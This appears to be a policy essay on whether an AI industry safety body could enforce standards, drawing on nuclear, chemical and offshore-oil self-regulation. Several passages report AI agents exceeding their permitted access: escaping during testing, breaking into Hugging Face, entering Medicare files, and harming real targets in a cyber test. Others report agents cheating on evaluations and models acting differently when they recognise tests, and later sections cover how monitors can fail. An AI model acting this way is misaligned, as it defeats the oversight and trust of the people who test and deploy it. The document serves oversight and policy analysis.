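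Every member of the association had to adopt the program, which had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes didn't specify what results companies should achieve. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox noted that a company might satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and their chief executives signed the results, but nobody from outside had to check them. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

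King and Lenox tested whether this worked, using the toxic emissions reports that federal law requires American factories to file. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant its size in the same branch of the industry.

Companies with the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation were more likely to join, including large companies, well-known ones and those that made mainly chemicals. So were companies that polluted more than similar companies. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that the program did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. The industry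 as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could point to large reductions that the program had not caused.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argued that the comparison was unreliable because companies chose whether to join. For example, if companies that struggled to cut pollution joined to get help, the program would look worse than it was. To address this, the researchers used conditions at a company's other plants, which could influence whether it joined without directly affecting pollution at the plant being studied. Local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might encourage Dow to join, but it would not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

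They applied this method to data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Participation did not reduce pollution relative to a plant's size, and in several versions of the analysis it increased toxic air pollution by 7 to 9 percent. In the results they published in 2013, which used a larger sample, they estimated that participating plants released 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the program.

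Participation did reduce accidents, according to *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered 2,963 plants over the same years. This may be because accidents harm the companies themselves, while emissions mostly harm other people. Accidents in the American chemical industry cause losses of $3 billion to $5 billion a year, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, and a company that has one may lose its own workers and equipment. If so, members would have good reason to use what they learned about preventing explosions, even if nobody checked, and much less reason to spend money on cleaner air.

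If that explanation is right, an AI body without penalties could still help with problems that hurt developers themselves, such as model theft. It would be less effective at getting developers to take precautions that mainly protect the public.

In 2005, the chemical association began requiring its members to get certificates from outside auditors. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that the requirement had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents may be too rare for the study to have detected a modest benefit. Still, an auditor can confirm that a company has a safety procedure without finding out whether anyone follows it.

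Barnett and King found that after the chemical industry formed Responsible Care, an accident at one company did less harm to the others, which was one improvement its founders wanted. This is a problem for the argument that shared damage will keep an industry body strict. If the body reassures the public, each member has less to fear from the others' accidents, and so less reason to police them, even if nobody has become safer. King and Lenox observed that a trade association can protect its members by changing how people see a problem instead of fixing it.

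### Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico, and BP's well leaked oil for almost three months. The federal government suspended deepwater drilling for several months, so the accident also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it.

President Barack Obama appointed a commission to investigate the accident, and it invited INPO's officials to one of its meetings. According to Claims Journal, co-chairman Bill Reilly said the commission might recommend a similar body for the oil industry, but only in addition to strong federal regulation. The chairman of American Electric Power argued that with such a body, oil companies would have shared lessons about well pressure and drilling long before the accident.

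The commission recommended an industry safety institute in its final report of January 2011. It saw INPO as an example of an industry responding to a disaster by holding itself to a higher standard than the government required. But it recognized that oil companies varied more in size and methods than nuclear operators did, depended on many contractors, and competed directly, so they would worry about revealing trade secrets to one another. The commission thought the institute should be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, because the latter was also the industry's main lobbyist.

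The industry created the Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute later that year. The center collects data on incidents, publishes guidance and accredits auditors, who examine the safety management systems that federal rules require of offshore operators. It does not grade every platform as INPO grades every plant, and no equivalent of NEIL backs it.

There has not been another blowout on that scale in American waters. But such accidents were already rare, and the government tightened its own rules after the spill, so the center may have contributed little to this record. The center's work gives a fair idea of what the Standards Authority would do, since accrediting auditors and setting rules for incident reports are two of the four tasks in the authority's reported plans.

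### Which differences mattered

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals in the 1990s | Offshore oil | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry program | INPO | Responsible Care | Center for Offshore Safety | Planned Standards Authority |
| Competition between members | Slight at first | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Who checks members | INPO's own evaluators | Members themselves | Accredited auditors | Accredited auditors, and perhaps the authority |
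| Heaviest penalty | Suspension, which threatens a plant's insurance | Expulsion, which the association had not used | Nothing comparable to INPO's | Not announced |
| Federal regulator | Can close a plant | Can punish illegal pollution | Can stop drilling | Cannot yet license models |
| Apparent result | Large, lasting improvement | Fewer accidents but no less pollution | Unclear | None yet |

All three of the older industries had a federal regulator with real power, so having a regulator does not explain why INPO did better. The regulator's connection to the industry body may matter more. The Environmental Protection Agency could punish a chemical company for breaking pollution laws, but it did not enforce Responsible Care's codes. INPO's findings can go to both the plant's insurer and the NRC.

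King and Lenox list other differences: fewer companies were involved in nuclear power, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC acted as what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent enough to be fair and know enough to find breaches. An AI body would have even fewer members than INPO, which should help, but regulation doesn't limit competition between AI developers, and no regulator plays the role the NRC did.

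Three industries are too few to show which difference mattered most. Responsible Care was unusually easy to test because the government had been collecting the same emissions data from members and non-members since before the program began. Nobody has comparable data on AI developers' precautions, so an AI version of Responsible Care could fail without anyone being able to prove it.

### Companies that reject coordination

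Mark Zuckerberg has given the clearest argument for staying out. He said in September that competition and legal liability already give every developer enough reason to be careful (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote, because customers will not want agents that ignore their instructions. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking other developers to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

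If Zuckerberg is right, an industry body has little to enforce. His argument is convincing for an assistant that deletes its user's files, but much less so for the Hugging Face attack, in which the victims were not customers of the company whose agents went wrong. The remaining deterrent is liability, which can be expensive. Weeks before Zuckerberg wrote, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by American states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, though it admitted no wrongdoing. But Facebook was by then more than 20 years old, and a penalty that arrives so late has little influence on a product launch.

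Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House accord, so its refusal is not a general objection to joining industry initiatives. Other companies are also selective. BetaKit reported that ten AI companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, agreeing to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, whose chief executive raised the cartel charge against the larger developers. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed.

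OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies taking part in all four efforts. This resembles the pattern in the chemical industry, where companies that depended on the industry's reputation were more likely to belong to its industry body. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, while Meta could lose its AI business and still have its social networks. Google fits this pattern less well, because it makes most of its money outside AI but is still helping to found the Standards Authority.

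New companies have even less reputation to protect, so they have less reason to join. Some nuclear start-ups, for example, have not joined INPO. The chemical industry also had the opposite problem, because heavy polluters were more likely to take part. A developer with weak safeguards might join an AI body to look respectable, and if the body could not inspect or expel it, the developer would benefit from the other members' reputations.

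### Open models and Chinese developers

In September, Mozilla estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* in Tom's Hardware. Mozilla favors open-source software, and the gap varies widely between tasks. But even a gap twice as long would be much shorter than the time it takes to set up an industry body.

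Many open-weight models come from China and cost less to use than American ones. Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that American developers' calls for a slowdown had "very suspicious timing", though she thinks their safety concerns are genuine as well as commercially convenient. Chinese developers have safety concerns too. ByteDance, for example, has set up a team to study the risks of more capable systems. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been warning American policymakers about Chinese open-weight models, so a Chinese company would be joining a body run by rivals who were lobbying against it.

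The US government is unlikely to force a slowdown on everyone. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. If Chinese officials reason the same way about the Americans, each government will refuse to pause and so confirm what the other expected.

### Can a body hold without them?

Whether AI developers would enforce an industry body's rules against one another depends mostly on how much they would lose by following those rules. Members lose little by sharing jailbreaks or using a common form for incident reports, and they would benefit even if no developer outside the body did the same. Such rules could last for years with only three or four members.

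Rules that take time, however, could use up much of a developer's lead. A six-week delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead, and Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use up half to three-quarters of it. If members waited that long with every new generation and nobody else did, open-weight developers could catch up within two generations. In practice it would probably take them longer, because they learn from the leaders' published research and models, so delaying the leaders would slow open-weight developers too.

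How much these rules would protect the public depends on the danger. An escape during testing is most serious when the model is among the most capable in the world, and the companies planning the Standards Authority train most of those models. Careful testing by those companies would therefore reduce the risk even if nobody else took part. Misuse is harder to contain, because once an open-weight model is as capable as the members' models were four months earlier, anyone can remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. An industry body would mainly delay misuse, which helps only if banks, hospitals and software companies use the time to repair their defenses.

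Members would also keep checking how close outside developers were to catching up. Anthropic's policy already makes a pause depend on whether the company has a significant lead. If every member adopted the same condition, the body's most demanding rules would lapse when an outsider came close, however well members had enforced them on one another.

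## Can an AI developer's safety be inspected?

Developers can enforce a rule on one another only if someone can tell when it has been broken, and there are reasons to doubt that anyone could. Developers build and protect their models in different ways, so a common standard may not fit them all. They also reveal little about their work, and even an inspector who saw everything might not be able to tell whether a model was safe.

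### Different models, different policies

One developer may train its model to refuse dangerous requests, another may filter them out with a separate program, and a third may restrict who can use the model. Some keep their models on their own servers, while others let anyone download them. A standard written for one of these approaches could be useless for the others, or favor the companies that already take that approach.

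The developers' own safety policies differ in similar ways. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies as they stood in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own. All 12 described safeguards for models in use and some form of accountability, and 11 described how they would protect model weights. Only nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. Eight said when they would stop developing a model.

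The companies' policies also covered different risks. Google DeepMind's covered misaligned models and harmful manipulation as well as weapons and cyberattacks, while Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere's included discriminatory decisions and insecure code.

Two companies may set different thresholds for the same danger. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Meta considers how far a model would *uniquely* enable one of the company's catastrophic scenarios. A model that made an attack much easier, but wasn't necessary for it, might cross OpenAI's threshold and not Meta's.

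An inspector could check whether each company follows its own policy, but the company with the weakest policy would then find it easiest to pass. To compare its members, an industry body has to hold them all to at least some of the same requirements.

### American reactors were varied too

Nuclear operators faced a similar problem. American utilities bought their reactors from four main manufacturers and often had them adapted to the site. France, by contrast, built long series of nearly identical plants. Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse had pressurized-water reactors, which heat water under pressure and make steam in a separate loop, while Peach Bottom's reactors boil the water in the reactor vessel.

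INPO could grade all the plants on one scale because it mostly judges how a plant is run, not how it is designed. Its complaint that Peach Bottom's managers spent too little time coaching staff would have made just as much sense at Davis-Besse. INPO still needed specialists for problems that affect only some designs, such as the corrosion at Davis-Besse, but it did not have to wait for the industry to agree on the best reactor.

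Differences among AI developers do not by themselves rule out inspection. An inspector could ask at any developer whether managers hear about bad test results, whether the safety team can delay a launch, and whether engineers fix the problems they find.

A more serious weakness in the comparison is that being well run does not show that an AI developer is safe. American power reactors all use ordinary water to cool the core, engineers have studied how they fail for decades, and the NRC has approved each design. The NRC has also long used a benchmark for the risk of core damage, one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year. A well-run plant is therefore probably fairly safe. An AI developer's staff, however, could follow every procedure and still train a model that is dangerous in a way they did not know how to test for.

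### What an inspector could check at any developer

In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, published the safety practices it considers most urgent. Its staff warn in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage its risks, especially as dangers now arise while a model is still in development. Daws reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (2026) that the guidance addresses gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models. AISI does not want to make its recommendations compulsory, but hopes they will lead to formal technical standards.

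Four days later, three US government agencies published ten voluntary practices for the same stage of development. They are aimed mainly at companies that train or test AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies want developers to:

- give each agent only the access its task requires, and route its network traffic through a monitored gateway;
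- assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their controls;
- be able to block or shut down an agent quickly;
- assess the risks before a training run or test, and start only when senior leaders are satisfied.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should plant decoys to reveal agents that have gone beyond their permitted limits. Before restarting an agent after an incident, they should confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. None of this depends on how a developer trained its model.

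The table sorts the main parts of AI safety by how easily an inspector could judge them in the same way at every developer.

| Area | What an inspector could look at | Is there a common measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Who can reach the model weights, and whether hired attackers can steal them | Yes, a five-level scale from the research organization RAND |
| Containment of agents | Network access, and whether agents can escape when told to try | Largely, since an escape is easy to recognize |
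| Incident handling | Logs, drills, and the time taken to notice and report a problem | Partly, now that US agencies have defined an incident |
| Authority to stop a run | Who can stop it, whether they ever have, and how long it takes | Yes, for speed; less so for whether staff feel free to use it |
| Dangerous abilities | Results of tests in biology, cybersecurity and similar fields | Partly, but tests go out of date and thresholds differ |
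| Alignment | The model's behavior in tests and its recorded reasoning | No |
| Acceptable risk | Whether the company has set a limit and kept to it | No |

Security is perhaps the most promising area to inspect first. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly level 3 on RAND's scale. Security at that level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not better-resourced attackers. Companies can reach the same level with different equipment, much as two plants with different reactors can get the same INPO grade.

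An inspector could also measure how long a developer takes to stop a run. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI let one continue for two hours after detecting an agent's escape. If this is true, an inspector should be able to find in the records when the first alert appeared, who saw it and when somebody stopped the run. Or the inspector could stage a false alarm and observe the response.

There is no comparable way to check alignment. The Frontier Model Forum, which has every reason to present its members' work as reliable, calls the measurement of AI safety "still relatively immature" in its *Issue Brief* on evaluations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI and warned that some new safety practices may undermine established ones.

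Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a different kind of problem, because better science would not solve it. Suppose two developers run the same tests, and each concludes that its new model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. One releases its model and the other does not. An inspector cannot say that either has broken a rule unless somebody has set a limit on that risk.

### What outsiders can see now

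Researchers from Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose. The December 2025 edition checked 13 companies against 100 indicators on subjects such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14. The members of the Frontier Model Forum scored in the middle.

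The average fell partly because the indicators and the list of companies changed, so the fall does not prove that each company became more secretive. A high score does not mean that a company is safe either. IBM is not a frontier developer, and it probably loses little by being open about its models, which rivals have less reason to copy.

The AI Safety Index is an attempt to grade safety itself. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for much stricter control of AI, publishes the index but leaves the grading to outside experts. In December 2025 they graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five were in the D range. No company got above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

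Like the scores for the White House commitments, these grades depend heavily on what the companies chose to disclose. Nuclear plants do not publish their INPO evaluations, so public transparency is not essential to inspection. Inspection depends on whether a developer would privately show an inspector what it will not publish, including things that make it look bad.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into files connected with an old data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Some of the files were not public. The incident also affected other federal and state data repositories, according to iTnews. The Australian public learned about it only in late September.

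How badly the three-month delay reflects on OpenAI depends on when the company found out. If its staff noticed in June, they kept quiet all summer. If they noticed only in September, the company was not monitoring its agents well enough to know that one had entered a government system. An inspector would recommend different remedies for a reporting failure and a detection failure.

To tell which it was, an inspector would need to see:

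- the agent's instructions and a complete record of what it did;
- which websites and systems it was allowed to reach, and which safeguards were switched off;
- any alerts that its actions triggered, with the time at which a person first read them;
- messages among staff about whether to tell the Australian government;
- records of similar runs, to see whether other agents had done the same thing unnoticed.

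A company's own summary of the incident could leave out any of these. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported only some of its losses of control, so an inspector should probably not let a developer choose which incidents to show. Internal messages would be the hardest to get, because they are the most embarrassing and the most useful in a lawsuit against the developer. Philadelphia Electric gave INPO its interview notes about the sleeping operators only after INPO insisted.

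Agreeing beforehand on what counts as an incident would also help. The US agencies' October guidance uses the term "SI (super intelligence) control incident" for significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that break its operator's limits or security measures. If nobody told OpenAI's agent to open the Medicare files, this definition would very likely cover what it did, even if nobody suffered lasting harm. The EU's definition of a serious incident is less clear on that point.

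The agencies also define a near miss, and ask companies to report both kinds of event to the government voluntarily and to tell the public as early as feasible. Australian ministers have proposed going further, with a regulator that could impose significant penalties on frontier developers that fail to allow independent evaluation or to quickly disclose rogue behavior by their agents.

### Why a model can pass a test and still be dangerous

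Full access to a developer's records would let an inspector reconstruct what a model had done, but predicting what it will do next is harder. For that, inspectors would have to rely mainly on tests, and a good result can mislead them in several ways.

The simplest is that there are too few tests. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *r* of tasks, the chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without misbehaving is

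(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A model that passes 1,000 tests in a row could still have a failure rate of about 0.3 percent, because a model with that rate would have a 5 percent chance of passing them all. At a million tasks a day, it would fail about 3,000 times a day. This may not matter for minor errors, but it does for a break-in at a hospital.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. A capable model may notice clues that it is being tested, such as an artificial task or an unusually empty computer system. In April 2026, AISI put an agent in a closed test environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

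Suppose a model recognizes nine in ten tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Passing 1,000 tests then gives the inspector only as much information as passing 100 would, and a failure rate of 3 percent is still plausible. The inspector will not know how many tests the model recognized, so cannot correct for this. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* recommends more work on this problem. Apollo, which tests models for deception, also wants outside evaluators to have enough time and access to design proper tests.

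Models may also score well by cheating. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for a test's answers. An inspector therefore has to read the record of a model's work to know whether a high score reflects skill at the task or cheating.

Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it too little computing power. AISI found that raising the usual limits changed how capable agents appeared and how fast they seemed to be improving. Two honest inspectors who set different limits could therefore put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold.

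### Reading a model's reasoning

One way to catch a model that behaves well only in tests is to monitor it during real use. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. That reasoning may include a plan to cheat, which a person or another AI system can read. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word monitorability for how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

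This evidence is useful but may not last. If a developer penalizes a model whenever it writes about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. Future models might also reason more in a form that people cannot read. AISI warned in the primer, as it had in a report in May, that some of the most useful monitoring methods could become less effective as AI develops. An inspector should therefore check periodically whether the monitors still work, for example by having an agent attempt something forbidden and seeing whether anyone notices.

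Outsiders have already started to inspect AI developers' safety measures. In July, AISI described early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally. An industry body could reasonably ask all its members to accept similar tests.

Developers can also argue that a model is safe without showing that it is aligned. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by miclchen, describes three kinds of argument that developers combine: that a model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that their controls would stop it if it tried, and that it has no goals that would lead it to try. The first argument gets harder to make as models improve, and the methods for judging a model's goals are the least developed. When Anthropic's researchers examined Claude Opus 4, they were moderately confident that it had no consistent dangerous goals but did not consider the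 evidence conclusive.

OpenAI similarly says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on its models' alignment to prevent harm. It therefore trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. An inspector could repeat the break-out test and get a fairly clear result.

For now, an inspector could meaningfully grade a developer's controls but not its models' intentions. Inspecting the controls would still be very useful, and would probably have caught some of the weaknesses behind the incidents of 2026. But controls matter less once a company sells a model to millions of customers who give it access to their own systems, so a top grade for containment should not reassure anyone about what happens after release.

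### Who would do the inspecting

Four kinds of inspector are plausible, and each would be strong where another is weak.

| Inspector | Access | Expertise | Risk to secrets | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers from rival developers | Whatever a company will show a competitor | The best and most current | Highest, because they return to a competitor | The members, through dues or loaned staff |
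| Embedded evaluators | Potentially the deepest, but so far less than promised | High, and they get to know one company well | Moderate, since they see a great deal but do not build rival models | Probably the developer, unless a law or industry body provides the money |
| Government institutes | Mostly voluntary in the UK and the US | High, especially in national security | Low between companies, higher between countries | Taxpayers |
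| Licensed private verifiers | Whatever the license and contract require | Varies from firm to firm | Moderate, and higher if one firm serves several developers | The developer |

**Engineers from rival companies** would understand what they saw, as INPO's borrowed staff do, but the risk to trade secrets depends on what they inspect. A reviewer who checks incident logs and shutdown drills does not need to know how a company trains its models, which is usually what it most wants to hide. Rivals could probably inspect one another's security and containment, but they would be a poor choice for examining an unreleased model.

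**Embedded evaluators** can catch problems that someone who visits only when a product is ready would miss. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that a model can do harm before its public release if employees misuse it, thieves steal it or it takes harmful actions by itself. An embedded evaluator can watch a training run, read the alerts and ask engineers why they ignored one.

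Bank supervision suggests how many staff this could require. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Teams of that size at five AI developers would total 75 to 100 people. The companies seem able to afford this, but it would take up much of the world's small supply of independent evaluators.

The main drawback of placing evaluators inside a company is that after years there they may come to see things as its managers do. Rotating them would help, though each newcomer would have to learn the company from scratch. Access is also a problem. According to thezvi, Anthropic and OpenAI have given less access than they promised. An evaluator who sees only what the company selects is not much better informed than one who reads its published reports.

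**Government institutes** do not depend on developers for money and can use secret intelligence about how attackers might misuse a model. AISI made this argument for state evaluators in 2024. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has hired good technical staff despite paying less than companies do, and that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

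But AISI has no legal power to make a developer share a model, and in September 2026 its access looked fragile. Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. The White House then reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold several new models from the British until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director said Anthropic had given no organization outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1, so the company had not singled AISI out.

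By October, AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The British AI minister acknowledged that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Methods are easier to share than models, and in July a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first joint guidance on evaluation, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

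AISI's experience also shows that inspection can be dangerous. In August it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organizations during one of its cyber tests. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to test the limits of what the models could do, which was common practice among evaluators. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concluded that evaluators should always monitor their tests and be able to stop them. In the centre's statement, its chief technology officer likewise said that detecting an incident afterwards was not enough.

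AISI paused its riskiest tests. It resumed most of its evaluations around the end of September, after restricting internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidering their design, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An industry body that ran its own tests would need the same precautions as the developers it inspected, and would lack credibility in grading their containment if its own were worse.

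### When developers choose their own referee

**Licensed private verifiers** are the newest idea. The government sets safety outcomes and licenses private organizations to certify that developers achieve them. Under California's SB 813, the best-known example, a developer that met the standards of a private organization accredited by the state's attorney general would gain some protection from lawsuits over harm caused by its models. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) wrote in July that the bill had failed that session, but California reportedly enacted it in September.

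Other governments are trying similar arrangements. Connecticut has set up a pilot program with up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help companies in court but would not fully protect them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than officials do, and that competition would keep their standards current.

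Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks competition would do the opposite. Developers would usually choose and pay their verifier, so a strict one would lose business to a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could shop around for the agency that would rate their securities highest. Protection from lawsuits would make this worse, because a developer would have a strong reason to get the certificate and less reason to take precautions it didn't require.

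His objection applies to the White House accord as well as to SB 813, because the companies that signed the accord are hiring their own auditors. The planned Standards Authority would accredit auditors, but the developers they audit would run it, so the companies would choose both their auditors and the people who accredit them.

Supporters of private verifiers reply that the government can revoke the license of any verifier that is too lenient. Weil answers that to do that, officials would need the expertise to second-guess technical judgments and the independence to resist powerful companies. He argues that a government with both would have much less need for private verifiers. He would rather leave inspection to insurers, at least for disasters small enough to insure.

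Product testing seems to contradict him, since manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test their electrical goods and people still trust its mark. Weil points out that fire insurers backed UL when it began in 1894, and that the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt. They therefore want a strict test. An AI developer's customers have less reason to demand one when the victims are strangers, as in the Hugging Face attack.

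Still, Weil probably asks too much of the government. The government needs far fewer experts to check a sample of a verifier's work than to inspect every developer itself. It can also stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

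An AI industry body could copy most of this without a new law. It could collect fees from all its members, assign the auditors itself and send a second team to repeat part of their work. If a developer refused an assigned auditor, the other members would at least learn something about that developer.

The method should work best for security, containment and incident handling, where a second team can repeat the attack or reread the logs, just as anyone who doubted an auditor in Gujarat could take another reading at the same chimney. But if a verifier concluded that a model was aligned, a second team could only offer another opinion, and the developer would prefer the more favorable one.

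## What a credible industry body would need

Inspectors can already judge a developer's security, containment and handling of incidents. Whether their findings changed anything would depend on how the industry body was set up. INPO, FINRA and bank supervisors offer precedents for most of the design choices, though people still disagree about several of those choices for AI.

### Who joins, and what keeps them in

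A statute is the most dependable way to make developers join. Congress could require membership of one body, as it does for brokers, or it could impose the duties directly and accept membership of an approved body as one way to meet them. The second option would let a developer that distrusted its rivals answer to a public agency instead. Some developers might not resist. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment. A senior OpenAI executive also endorsed a plan for compulsory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But a statute would have to pass Congress and overcome the president's opposition.

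Insurance compels a developer to join only if the law makes it buy cover, or if its customers do.

Cloud companies could press developers to join, without action from Congress, by renting their largest computing clusters only to members. This would affect even a start-up with no reputation to protect, but not Google or Meta, which run their own data centers. The suppliers would also be poor judges, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell computing power to developers while building models of their own. If they agreed to refuse non-members, they would risk an antitrust case.

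Government purchasing is probably the best place to start. Federal agencies already expect cloud services to pass a common security review, and the White House could similarly ask AI developers that sell to the government to join an approved safety body. This would have little effect on developers with few government customers. A developer that earned 2 percent of its revenue from federal contracts would rather lose them than follow a rule that cost it 3 percent. The government might also make an exception for a model it badly wanted.

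The body should make it hard for developers to leave quickly, however they joined, so that a developer can't resign on the day it fails an inspection. Members could agree to give a year's notice and to remain bound by the rules and any open findings during that year.

### Votes, money and staff

Jeff Place told Gallier that the chief executives on INPO's board "expect us to be demanding of their performance", and INPO's record suggests many of them do. But AI developers compete far more directly than utilities, so their industry body would need more outsiders on its board, as FINRA has.

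Even if outsiders hold a majority of seats, they may be unable to pass rules that developers oppose. Suppose five developers hold five of 11 seats and people from outside the industry hold six. If a new rule needs a simple majority, the outsiders can pass it on their own when they all agree. If it needs two-thirds, or eight votes, any four developers can block it. The body could instead require a simple majority to tighten a standard and two-thirds to relax one, so that the developers would need three outsiders' votes to weaken a standard.

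It also matters who picks the outsiders. Members might choose sympathetic ones, and a president might choose political allies. Splitting the appointments between a public agency and scientific bodies, with single fixed terms, would reduce both risks. Developers' representatives are useful for writing standards because they know which ones are practical, but they should not decide cases against a competitor. INPO's training board is a reasonable model for those decisions, since three of the five people at each sitting come from outside the utilities.

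The body would be cheap by the industry's standards. If it employed 150 people at an average of $600,000 each, to compete with what developers pay, its staff would cost $90 million a year. Split equally among five members, that would be $18 million each, about 0.14 percent of the revenue OpenAI projected for 2025. Computing power for tests would add to the cost, perhaps considerably.

A member could threaten to leave and take its fifth of the budget with it. The body should therefore set dues by a fixed formula, collect them a year ahead and keep another year's costs in reserve. Inspectors may also go easy on companies they hope to work for. A one-year ban on taking such jobs after leaving the body would help, but a year is a long time in AI, and some good candidates would refuse the inspector's job on those terms. Paying inspectors during that year would be expensive but would probably put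 off fewer of them.

### What to inspect, and how often

An AI body needs some precise rules, like FINRA's, and some broad criteria, like INPO's. For example, it could fine a developer that failed to stop a running agent and all its copies within five minutes. It would do better to grade developers on whether bad news reaches the chief executive.

The inspectors should spend time at headquarters as well as with the engineers. Place told Gallier that INPO examines corporate performance, which the NRC does not typically do. At an AI developer, inspectors could ask who has overruled the safety team in the past year and whether the directors heard about it.

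Alignment is harder to include, because nobody can grade it reliably. The body could require each developer to write down why it believes a model is safe, and have inspectors comment on the explanation without grading it. The body might be able to set a standard for monitoring sooner. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman and Brockman proposed in their November essay that the criteria for passing the first capability threshold focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

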